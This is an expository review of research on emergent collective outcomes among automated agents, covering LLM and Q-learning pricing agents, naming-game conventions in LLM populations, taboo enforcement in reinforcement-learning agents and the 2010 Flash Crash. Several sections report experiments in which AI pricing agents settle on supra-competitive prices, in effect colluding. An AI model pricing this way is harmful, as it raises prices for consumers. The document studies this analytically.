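There is less evidence that the agents punish price cuts. With the profit prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.01 on average after its rival's price fell by 0.10. The agent's price also depended on its own previous price, so its response to a lasting cut of that size would grow to about 0.02. If both sellers charged 1.775 and one permanently cut its price to 1.60, the other would eventually lower its price only to about 1.74. The seller that made the cut would then earn 0.338 per period instead of 0.322, so the average response is too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. But these figures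 come from ordinary price movements, and agents may react more strongly to a large, deliberate cut.

Punishment should also be less effective when agents care less about the future. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price stayed almost the same, at 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. By contrast, lowering the discount factor had sharply reduced the Q-learners' profits. But a vague sentence about preferring earlier profit is a much weaker change than a lower discount factor, and more precise instructions do affect prices.

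### Which differences between agents lower prices?

Competing firms are unlikely to use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several differences between agents in the same market. Their main agent was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (only current profit counts). Each pair played ten runs. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

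| Pair of agents | Average final price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Both count only current profit | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| One patient, one counts only current profit | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| Both patient, one with 32 and one with 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 0.07 |
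| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 0.24 |

The last two rows give the lower of the two final prices, because none of those runs converged.

A difference in patience reduced the price from 22 to 10 percent above the Nash price, and a difference in access to data reduced it to 7 percent. Keppo and colleagues conclude that diversity itself disrupts coordination, but their figures only partly support this. The mixed pair's price of 1.62 is close to 1.64, the midpoint between the price set by two patient agents and the price set by two agents that count only current profit. Replacing a patient agent with an impatient one therefore lowers prices, but the mismatch doesn't seem to lower them further. The data-access experiment has no pair in which neither agent sees its rival's prices, so it can't separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of less information.

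The low prices between Q-learners and language models may have more to do with meeting a new partner than with the type of algorithm. Keppo and colleagues attribute them to a clash between two types of algorithm, but they had trained each Q-learner against another Q-learner before pairing it with a language model. In the rematching test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices also fell when frozen Q-learners met unfamiliar Q-learners.

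Model size made little difference to prices, although the pair with one large and one small model took 458 periods to converge, compared with 195 for two large models. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and then followed the larger model's price.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens with more sellers, with prices 36 percent above the competitive (Nash) price for three sellers, 11 percent for four and 3 percent for five. These percentages all use the Nash price for two sellers, but the Nash price falls as sellers enter, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Compared with the Nash price for the same number of sellers, prices are about 46, 23 and 15 percent higher. The three sellers reached 2.00, the monopoly price for a market of that size. Coordination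 did become harder with more sellers, since four took 542 periods to converge and five never converged, but prices stayed well above the Nash price.

In a smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, two patient agents settled at an average price of 2.31, far above the monopoly price. At that price each would earn about 0.24, barely more than the Nash profit of 0.22. A patient and an impatient agent settled at 2.00, where each would earn about 0.33. Here the difference in patience lowered the price but raised profits, so a lower price is not always a sign of weaker collusion.

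### Four vendors in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) combined models from different companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was its provider's cheapest model, and Lee kept their reasoning to a minimum. Four sellers competed in each market for 200 periods, using a shortened version of the profit prompt. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times.

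| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

GPT's profit gain was negative because prices in most runs drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, not because of competition. Two GPT agents among the four sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling, whatever model the other two used.

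On average, mixing models did not reduce profits by a statistically significant amount. Markets with two Gemini agents tended to earn more than the single-model markets would suggest, while the market with one agent of each model earned much less. Lee cautions that no difference for a particular mixture remains significant in the main test after correction for the number of comparisons. The result for Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of runs.

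The opening prices help explain the pattern. Every Gemini agent in every run began at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. A market with Gemini started higher and tended to stop at a higher price.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices never fell from 3.00. Each seller earned less than half the Nash profit, and a seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 14 times as much. The agents nevertheless called this a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. They resemble Q-learners that get locked into repeating their first price, except that the language models started at the same price because of their training.

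Once prices had settled, agents usually did not retaliate when a rival undercut them. After period 30, a Gemini agent that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and a Claude agent did so 18 percent of the time. DeepSeek agents benefited from this. In markets with Gemini agents, they charged 1.79 on average while the Gemini agents charged 1.85, so the Gemini agents kept the market price high but received less of the profit.

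Lee's results also weaken the case that fear of price wars explains high prices in general. "Price war" appeared in the notes of DeepSeek agents in 53 percent of periods, compared with 4 percent for Claude, but Claude's markets were far more profitable. The count doesn't distinguish between avoiding a price war and starting one. Still, an explanation that fits GPT-4 may not fit other models.

### The same kind of model in a different interface

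*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines how the software around a language model affects prices. In its main market, the two products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, so the Nash price is close to cost. High prices are hard to sustain in this market, and 20 of 21 pairings of conventional learning algorithms without UCB ended at competitive prices after ten million periods.

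Two language-model agents could keep prices high when each saw the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a single price each period. In another design, each agent saw a summary of its own past profits and set the probability of charging each possible price, and the program drew prices from those probabilities. The agents chose new probabilities every 25 periods, and their prices moved toward competitive levels. A full price record makes it easy for an agent to notice that both sellers have charged the same high price and to repeat it. With a profit summary, an unsuccessful attempt at a high price mainly makes lower prices look better.

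Some mixed pairs never settled on a fixed price. An agent with the full record held a high price, and an agent that could not see its rival's prices learned to stay just below it. Occasionally, the first agent briefly cut its price to win customers. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. Both sellers could stay above cost throughout, so the collective outcome may be a cycle in which neither price is stable.

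A regulator therefore could not predict a firm's prices just from knowing which model it uses. Prices also depend on the agent's instructions, the information it sees, the format of its answers and its competitors.

### German gas stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German gas stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. They could then compare local markets before and after adoption.

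According to Lee's summary, margins in markets with two competing stations rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. If the software raised margins simply by modeling customers better, a single adopter should also have gained. This suggests that the higher margins came from how the two stations' pricing interacted.

The contrast also makes it less likely that margins rose in Germany mainly because one seller had faster pricing technology than the others. A model by Brown and MacKay, which Lee cites, shows that such an advantage can raise prices for all sellers, but margins should then have risen when the first seller adopted the technology.

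But prices and margins can't show what the software was doing. The stations' programs might have learned to punish price cuts, made the same mistakes about what a lower price would earn, or followed matching rules that a programmer wrote. Two stations might also have bought the same product. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the programs themselves, or at least tests of how they respond to a forced price cut. Stations that install software may also differ from those that don't, or may install it when local conditions are changing, which makes it harder to measure the software's effect on prices and margins.

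Many commercial pricing products may follow fixed rules rather than learn. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 27 percent of companies selling automatic repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

### When rivals use the same supplier

Independent learning differs from competitors handing their pricing to one company. That company can collect private information from several firms and design its software to raise their prices together. If someone chose that collective outcome, it would not be emergent under the working test.

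Two American cases illustrate the concern. Normann and colleagues recount that in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the US Department of Justice argued that competing hotels had delegated their pricing to the same provider. Keppo and colleagues discuss the department's settlement with RealPage, which targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing software. Because neither arrangement requires the programs to discover coordination themselves, any high prices that result are weak evidence of what Q-learners or language models do on their own.

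Firms that use the same supplier do not always share a goal, however. Each of four firms could rent the same language model, keep its data private and ask the model to maximize only that firm's profit. The supplier would strongly influence all four prices without aiming at any particular price level. Lee's Gemini agents all began at 3.00 for this reason. This case still meets the first condition for a collective objective, although the firms' choices are no longer statistically independent, because the same training shaped all of them.

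The German results fit either situation. If both stations had the same supplier, margins might have risen only after the second station adopted the software because the supplier could then coordinate their prices. If the stations had separate programs, the second adoption might have given each program a rival that responded predictably. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing who supplied the software and what data it used.

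### Are the simulated markets too simple?

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market omits many real-world complications and that they examined only one time horizon. In their market, costs never change, the number of sellers is fixed, and each agent controls only a price. Lee's experiment adds more sellers and models but keeps the same demand formula.

The German study answers part of this objection. Real stations face changing costs and demand, and margins still rose when both competitors adopted the software, so high prices are not confined to simulated markets. But the study covers only one industry, and it does not confirm the mechanisms found in simulations, because researchers can observe punishment, lock-in or the effect of an inserted note only when they have access to the agents.

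In nearly all simulations, every firm must use a pricing agent and cannot turn it off. This simplification may matter more than the demand formula. Normann and colleagues studied the choice of whether to use an agent in a laboratory experiment, in which 300 people played repeated pricing games in pairs. One group set its own prices. The others could hand their pricing to a Q-learning program for a whole game or receive recommendations they could ignore.

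The program had already learned to charge the monopoly price with a copy of itself and to punish a price cut for one round. When both sellers charged the monopoly price of 4, each earned 120. Undercutting earned 180, but the punishment reduced the next round's profit to 30. With a 95 percent chance of another round, the expected profit over two rounds was 208.5 for undercutting (180 + 0.95 × 30) and 234 for keeping the price at 4. The participants also knew that the program could increase their profits.

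Adoption of the program ranged from 45 to 86 percent, depending on the group and the game. But participants often overrode its recommendations or undercut its prices, and fewer chose it as they gained experience. In the last of the five games, prices were significantly higher in the group that had no access to a program than in either group that did.

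## How do populations of agents settle on conventions that nobody chose?

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and each agent follows it because the others do. Driving on the right is an example, since driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis analyzed conventions as solutions to recurring coordination problems. According to *Lexical Consensus* (2026), Luc Steels and colleagues later showed that artificial agents can develop a shared vocabulary by playing language games, and Baronchelli and others showed in 2006 how a whole population can do so without central control.

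The pricing programs' habits worked only with the partners they had trained with, whereas a convention lets an agent coordinate with any member of its population, even one it has never met.

### The naming game

In the minimal naming game, agents have to agree on a name for an object. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the standard rules. Each agent keeps a private, initially empty list of names. At each step, two randomly chosen agents meet, one as speaker and one as hearer. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the name is already on the hearer's list, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it.

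Suppose there are four agents. Agent 1 meets agent 2 and invents the name Q, while agent 3 meets agent 4 and invents M. Agent 2 then says Q to agent 3, which now knows both names. When agent 1 also says Q to agent 3, agent 3 recognizes it and deletes M. Agent 4 is now the only one using M, and it will switch after hearing Q twice. But if agent 3 had spoken to agent 2 first, M could have spread in the same way.

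Physicists call this symmetry breaking. The rules treat all names alike, but the population ends up with one. A name that becomes more common than the others by chance is more likely to succeed in the next conversation, and each success removes the other names from both agents' lists.

In the versions researchers use with people and language models, both agents choose a name at the same time. They earn points if the names match and usually lose points if they don't. Nobody earns anything for agreement across the whole population.

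### Rare errors and the long run

A population can settle on a convention that is worse for everyone than another one available to it. Suppose agents meet in pairs and each chooses A or B. An agent that chooses A receives a reward of 5 if its partner also chooses A and 0 otherwise, while an agent that chooses B receives 3 either way. Every agent is better off when all choose A than when all choose B. If a share *x* of the population chooses A, the average reward for choosing A is 5*x*, which is more than 3 only if *x* is above 60 percent. Below that share, B gives the higher average reward, so agents that learn from their rewards can settle on B.

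Now take ten agents who each choose whatever would have paid more against the previous round's choices, except for an occasional error. Starting from all-A, four simultaneous errors leave six agents choosing A, and the two options pay the same. A fifth error makes B better, and everyone switches. Starting from all-B, it takes seven simultaneous errors to make A better. If we assume that the agents return to their old convention after a tie, we can calculate how long each convention lasts:

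| Chance that an agent errs in a round | Average duration of all-A | Average duration of all-B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 610 rounds | 110,000 rounds |
| 1% | 41 million rounds | 860 billion rounds |

The population therefore spends more than 99 percent of its time at or near all-B, and this share approaches 100 percent as errors become rarer. All-B is the only stochastically stable state here, meaning the only state whose long-run share of time stays above zero as the error rate approaches zero.

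Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved a general version of this result for large populations and symmetric games with two options. Persistent random errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which everyone chooses the option that earns more on average against a partner equally likely to choose either. In the example, that option is B, which would earn 3 against such a partner, while A would earn 2.5. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces stochastic stability to Foster and Young in 1990 and notes that several researchers, including Young in 1993, found the same link with risk dominance under fairly wide assumptions.

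B also has the higher potential, 3 against 2, where the potential tracks what each agent gains by switching alone. Jaleel and Shamma (2018), in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, explain why this matters for log-linear learning, in which one random agent at a time applies the softmax rule to its current payoffs. In a potential game, the long-run probability of a combination of actions *a* is proportional to

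e^(φ(*a*)/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. With two agents and a temperature of 0.2, both choosing B is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as both choosing A.

But we can't tell from stochastic stability what a population will do within a realistic time. With an error rate of 1 percent, a population that started at all-A would stay there for 41 million rounds on average, so an experimenter would probably never see it leave. Jaleel and Shamma also compare log-linear learning with a simpler rule, under which an agent considers only one random alternative. Both rules lead to the same long-run distribution, but populations can take quite different paths to it, and agents with more information don't necessarily reach the highest potential sooner.

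The prediction also depends on how agents learn. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* examines a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which agents meet in random pairs and then all copy whichever option earned more on average. In our example, if everyone is choosing B and two agents choose A by mistake and happen to meet, those two earn 5 each while the others earn 3, so the whole population switches to A. Leaving all-A takes three errors. If three agents choose B and each meets an agent choosing A, the seven agents choosing A earn 20/7, or about 2.86, on average, which is less than the agents choosing B earn. All-A is stochastically stable under this rule because leaving it takes more errors than reaching it.

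Even then, large populations can settle on B. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* shows that at any fixed error rate, however low, a large enough population mostly plays the risk-dominant option, even when the other option is stochastically stable.

Agents' attitudes to risk can also change which convention wins. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), the winner is still the convention that is harder to leave, but the share of agents who must choose an option before it becomes worthwhile depends on how the agents value risk. For example, if agents like risk slightly and value a gamble at 5 ln(average of e^(payoff/5)), they would choose A once about 48 percent of the others did, instead of 60 percent. Leaving all-A would then take six errors and leaving all-B only five, so A would win.

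### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language models form conventions in a naming game. Each population consisted of copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 (each with 70 billion parameters), or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the letters in random order, along with a record of its last five interactions. The prompt described a game with one other player and didn't mention a population.

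Populations of 24 agents reached consensus with all four models. Three of the models took about 15 population rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. A population round is a unit of time that grows with the number of agents. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of population rounds, and agents also agreed on a name when they could choose from all 26 letters.

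The populations didn't choose all names equally often, even when individual agents had no clear preference. The researchers showed this most directly with just two names, Q and M. They asked agents with an empty memory to choose thousands of times, then ran 40 populations of each model. They also tested how many committed agents, who always use the rival name, it takes to overturn an established convention:

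| Model | First choices for M | Runs ending in M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias and report it for all four models. The evidence for Claude is weak. Its populations split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. Claude populations also needed the same number of committed agents to overturn either name. With the names F and J, even Llama 3 populations split 24 to 16, which could easily happen by chance.

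For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced the bias to how agents respond to their first few interactions. An agent almost always repeats a name that has just succeeded and usually switches after a mismatch. Suppose an agent that has succeeded with M meets one that has succeeded with Q. If both switch, they swap names and neither name gains a user. But the agent using M keeps its name 15.9 percent of the time, and the agent using Q only 6.4 percent. M therefore gains a user about 15 percent of the time (0.159 × 0.936) and loses one about 5 percent of the time (0.064 × 0.841). Over many meetings, this small difference can lead the whole population to adopt M.

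First choices don't reveal this difference, and the next choices can be misleading. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 48.7 percent of the time in their second interaction and 56.3 percent in their third. A slight preference can also have a large effect in simulations of the simple naming game. When agents that knew both names were slightly more likely to say one of them, populations of 24 converged on that name.

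### How many committed agents does it take?

Before adding the committed agents, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful uses of the established name. If the committed group was too small, the population settled into a mixed state in which the committed agents still used the new name. If the group was above a critical size, every agent adopted the new name.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent of the population (Llama 3, to overturn Q) to 67 percent (Llama 2, to overturn M). Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. The paper cites theoretical predictions of 10 to 40 percent and laboratory experiments in which groups of people changed their convention at about 25 percent.

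The favored name was usually harder to overturn, much as it took more errors to leave all-B than all-A in our example. But the percentages also depend on the time limit, because for every model except Llama 3, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if the change happened within 30 population rounds. A smaller group might have succeeded with more time, especially if agents sometimes depart from the convention on their own. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs per test, with a shorter memory and a larger population.

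*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) made a wider comparison and found even larger differences between models. Two models abandoned an established convention when 20 percent of the agents were committed to another, and five needed 30 percent or more. Two others did not abandon it at any share tested, and two never formed a convention. In one run with six committed agents out of 24, the new convention took over after 162 interactions.

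The same study found that every model that formed a convention did so faster than the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. The fastest model was 28 times as fast. The slowest, Qwen2.5-7B, was about twice as fast and reached agreement in only two of three runs. Language models therefore often form conventions quickly, but we can't assume that every population will form one or that 25 percent is a general tipping point.

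Real agents also meet some agents more often than others. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents on networks where each has three neighbors, after checking that the agents have no strong initial preference for a symbol. Earlier research on naming games found that the time to consensus depends on how clustered a network is and how many steps separate its members.

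### Did the models already know the answer?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes two objections to these findings. The first is that the simulation code reduces an agent's list of names to the last name that matched. This makes further matches on that name more likely, so it would be trivial for agents to keep choosing it.

The more serious objection is that the models may simply be reproducing known results about coordination games from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how play would develop. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that play would converge, though less reliably. Replacing the letters with unusual symbols wouldn't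 solve the problem, because a model could still recognize the structure of the game.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the rule for updating lists is a standard part of the naming game and only helps a pair agree. It doesn't explain how pairs that started with different names end up sharing one. The rule also treats all names alike, so it can't explain why Llama 3 populations ended on M in every run.

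They then asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. The models always answered one player. Repeating the first successful name forever is good advice in a two-player game, but in a population it could leave different pairs stuck with different names. The agents didn't follow this advice rigidly. In the Llama 3.1 data, an agent that had succeeded with M and then met an agent using Q switched to Q 84 percent of the time.

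The reply also points out that a model reciting a known result should keep an established convention, yet committed minorities overturned conventions and Llama 3.1 populations dropped Q without any pressure. This is good evidence against a memorized script for the whole population, but weaker evidence that the outcome is independent of training.

Training may well have taught the models to repeat what worked and otherwise copy their partner. It can also make them prefer a particular answer. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A before they had any memory, and their populations settled on A. The bias toward M is harder to see, but it must come from how the models respond to particular memories, which training also shaped. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training showed a similar bias when the names were two random strings. Its agents chose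 one string 50.6 percent of the time at first and 63.0 percent in the second interaction.

Someone who knew a model's response to every possible memory could therefore simulate the population and predict the bias. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) does this with response probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four models, simulating populations for up to 100,000 rounds without querying the models again. Such a simulation doesn't need a rule that makes the population agree.

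Agents can also form conventions without having read about coordination games. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), neural networks learned a shared vocabulary by interacting. With about 100,000 interactions per agent, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 communicated successfully 99, 97 and 96 percent of the time. Average conventionality, which measures how much agents use the same words, was 91 to 92 percent at all three sizes. Prior knowledge may still explain why language models agree so quickly.

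### Arbitrary rules that agents learn to enforce

Agents follow a naming convention because they are rewarded for using the same name as others. Other social rules depend on punishment, and some seem to have no purpose of their own. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies how reinforcement-learning agents learn to enforce and obey such rules.

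Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, gathered berries on a grid. Each berry earned 4 points, but one of the 24 types was poisonous. One hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which type was poisonous.

The agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from its target. In some populations, eating a forbidden berry changed how an agent looked to the others. Punishing such an agent earned 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The study compared populations with no forbidden berries, with only the poisonous berry forbidden, and with a harmless berry forbidden as well.

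Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, they first got better at punishing offenders and then ate fewer forbidden berries. Adding the pointless taboo helped them avoid the poisonous berry throughout training. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra taboo gave agents more chances to practice punishing and to learn what led to punishment. It also seemed to make accurate punishment more stable. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, but those with both taboos didn't.

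The extra taboo had a more limited effect on total reward. Each justified punishment still reduced the group's total reward by 20 points, and populations with the extra taboo earned significantly more only in the middle of training (the third and fourth of ten periods, after correction for multiple comparisons). The later version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), also reports that the harmless-berry taboo improved overall returns.

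To see when a pointless taboo helps, the 2020 study varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28 and the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps. All three changed the benefit significantly. It tended to be larger with more players, more berry types and longer delays, but it didn't rise steadily with any of them and was highest with eight players. This gives some support to the idea that extra practice matters most when the poison is hard to identify, but doesn't establish how the practice helps.

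The researchers chose the forbidden berries, so the taboos themselves weren't emergent. The environment also marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The agents had to learn to enforce the taboos and comply with them. Avoiding the harmless berry benefited an agent only because the others had learned to punish those who ate it.

### Is agreement the population's objective?

In the naming game, population-wide agreement meets the working test for a collective objective. Each agent earns points only for matching its current partner, yet populations of several sizes reach agreement starting with empty memories, and they usually return to it after small disturbances.

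Whether a particular name is also part of the objective depends on the population. Claude populations ended with M in 26 runs and with Q in 14, so they reliably reached agreement, but not always on the same name. Llama 3 populations ended with M every time, and overturning it took six committed agents out of 48. We can reasonably describe their collective objective as agreement on M, although no agent clearly preferred M at the start.

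But a population that reliably reaches agreement may not behave like a single agent that wants agreement. When a few committed agents never change the name they use, the others could restore full agreement by adopting that name. They don't do so if the committed group is below the critical size, and mismatches continue.

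## How do trading agents produce a crash that none of them wants?

Trading programs, like pricing programs, react to one another through prices. Their best-known collective outcome is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour that afternoon. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points in minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. In the official account, the crash began when an investor tried to protect itself against losses.

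### Thirty-six minutes in May

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published that account as *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records. Both focus on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000.

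| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini price steadies and then rises |
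| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 other securities, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop |

The program's target was to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. Over the three days before the crash, the market had traded about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. During the crash it sold about 2,600 a minute, so if it met its target, the market must have been trading about 29,000 contracts a minute.

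Volume rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, so high volume doesn't always mean there are plenty of buyers. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) describes this "hot-potato" effect among high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long. Suppose these traders resold each contract five times within a minute before somebody kept it. Every contract the selling program sold would then add six to the volume, and the program would sell another 0.54 of a contract in the next minute (9 percent of six). Repeated every minute, this would more than double the program's rate of selling, even though the resales added no lasting buyers.

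The fast traders could not have absorbed the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. Another group of nearly 200, which they call market makers, also bought and sold all day without building up large positions. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, but in the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of these extra contracts went to traders who probably bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

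Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and the price dropped further. The exchange's software then stopped trading, as it was designed to do when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. For five seconds, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but the exchange filled none of them. Trading restarted with an auction.

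### What caused the fall?

The press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, although the regulators did not name it. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the company said that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the contract that day and that it had not intended to disrupt the market.

The case for blaming the sale rests mainly on its size. It was the largest one-day change in any trader's position so far that year, and it far exceeded what the intermediaries were willing to hold. But the timing suggests that the sale was not enough by itself to cause the crash. FOW reported that regulators were examining a firm that had only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. If this was the same seller, it kept selling for more than five minutes after prices began to recover.

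CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the official findings, he noted that economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, called futures a moderating factor. At the height of the crash, the E-mini's price range within a minute was at times only a fifth of that of a fund tracking the same index. But CME had an interest in defending its market, and a smaller price swing in futures doesn't rule out that the selling started there.

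Accounts also differ on how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders that waiting buyers would fill at once. But a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half the program's sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

The role of the fast traders is more contested. In a June 2010 survey, over 80 percent of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to that day's volatility. Slides for an early version of *The Flash Crash* cite this survey but say that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. The published analysis compares second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in price. While the price was falling, this relationship was the same as on the previous three days for the fast traders,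 but it changed for the market makers.

But ordinary trading can still do harm when few buy orders are waiting. In the morning, there had been buy orders for roughly 100,000 contracts or more, so a sale of 2,000 would have had little effect. By the time the fast traders sold that many, almost all the buy orders were gone. Some people in the industry did not accept that passing contracts around had mattered, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* suggested that this "hot potato" trading might be a distraction.

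The programs in this crash mostly followed fixed rules. The selling program kept its 9 percent target when the price collapsed, and these accounts give no evidence that the fast traders' programs were learning by trial and error. The crash is therefore good evidence of what automated traders can do to one another, but it doesn't show what learning agents would learn to do.

### The feedback loop

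A price fall can cause sales, and the sales can cause a further fall. Suppose every fall of 1 percent triggers enough selling to lower the price by another *g* percent. An initial fall of *x* percent then grows to

*x*(1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = *x*/(1 − *g*),

provided that *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.5, the fall doubles. If *g* is 1 or more, the fall continues until the sellers have nothing left to sell, new buyers arrive or somebody stops the trading.

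The size of *g* depends on how many agents react, how much each sells and how far each sale moves the price. Sales move the price further when fewer buyers are waiting, so *g* can rise during a crash as buyers withdraw. One reason to withdraw is the cost of staying in the market. In a model by Huang and Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues discuss, this cost leads intermediaries to keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden excess of sell orders. A crash can then happen without any bad news about the companies whose shares are falling.

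Agents may sell after a price fall because they expect another one, or because they have no choice. Paulin and colleagues describe the second case, known as a margin spiral. For example, a fund might own $100 million in shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million in loans, and have a lender that lets it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the shares lose 5 percent, the fund has $95 million in shares but only $15 million of its own money, so it may hold only $75 million in shares and has to sell $20 million. If that sale lowers the price by another 1 percent, the fund has to sell $3 million more. Other funds that own the same shares also lose money and may have to sell too.

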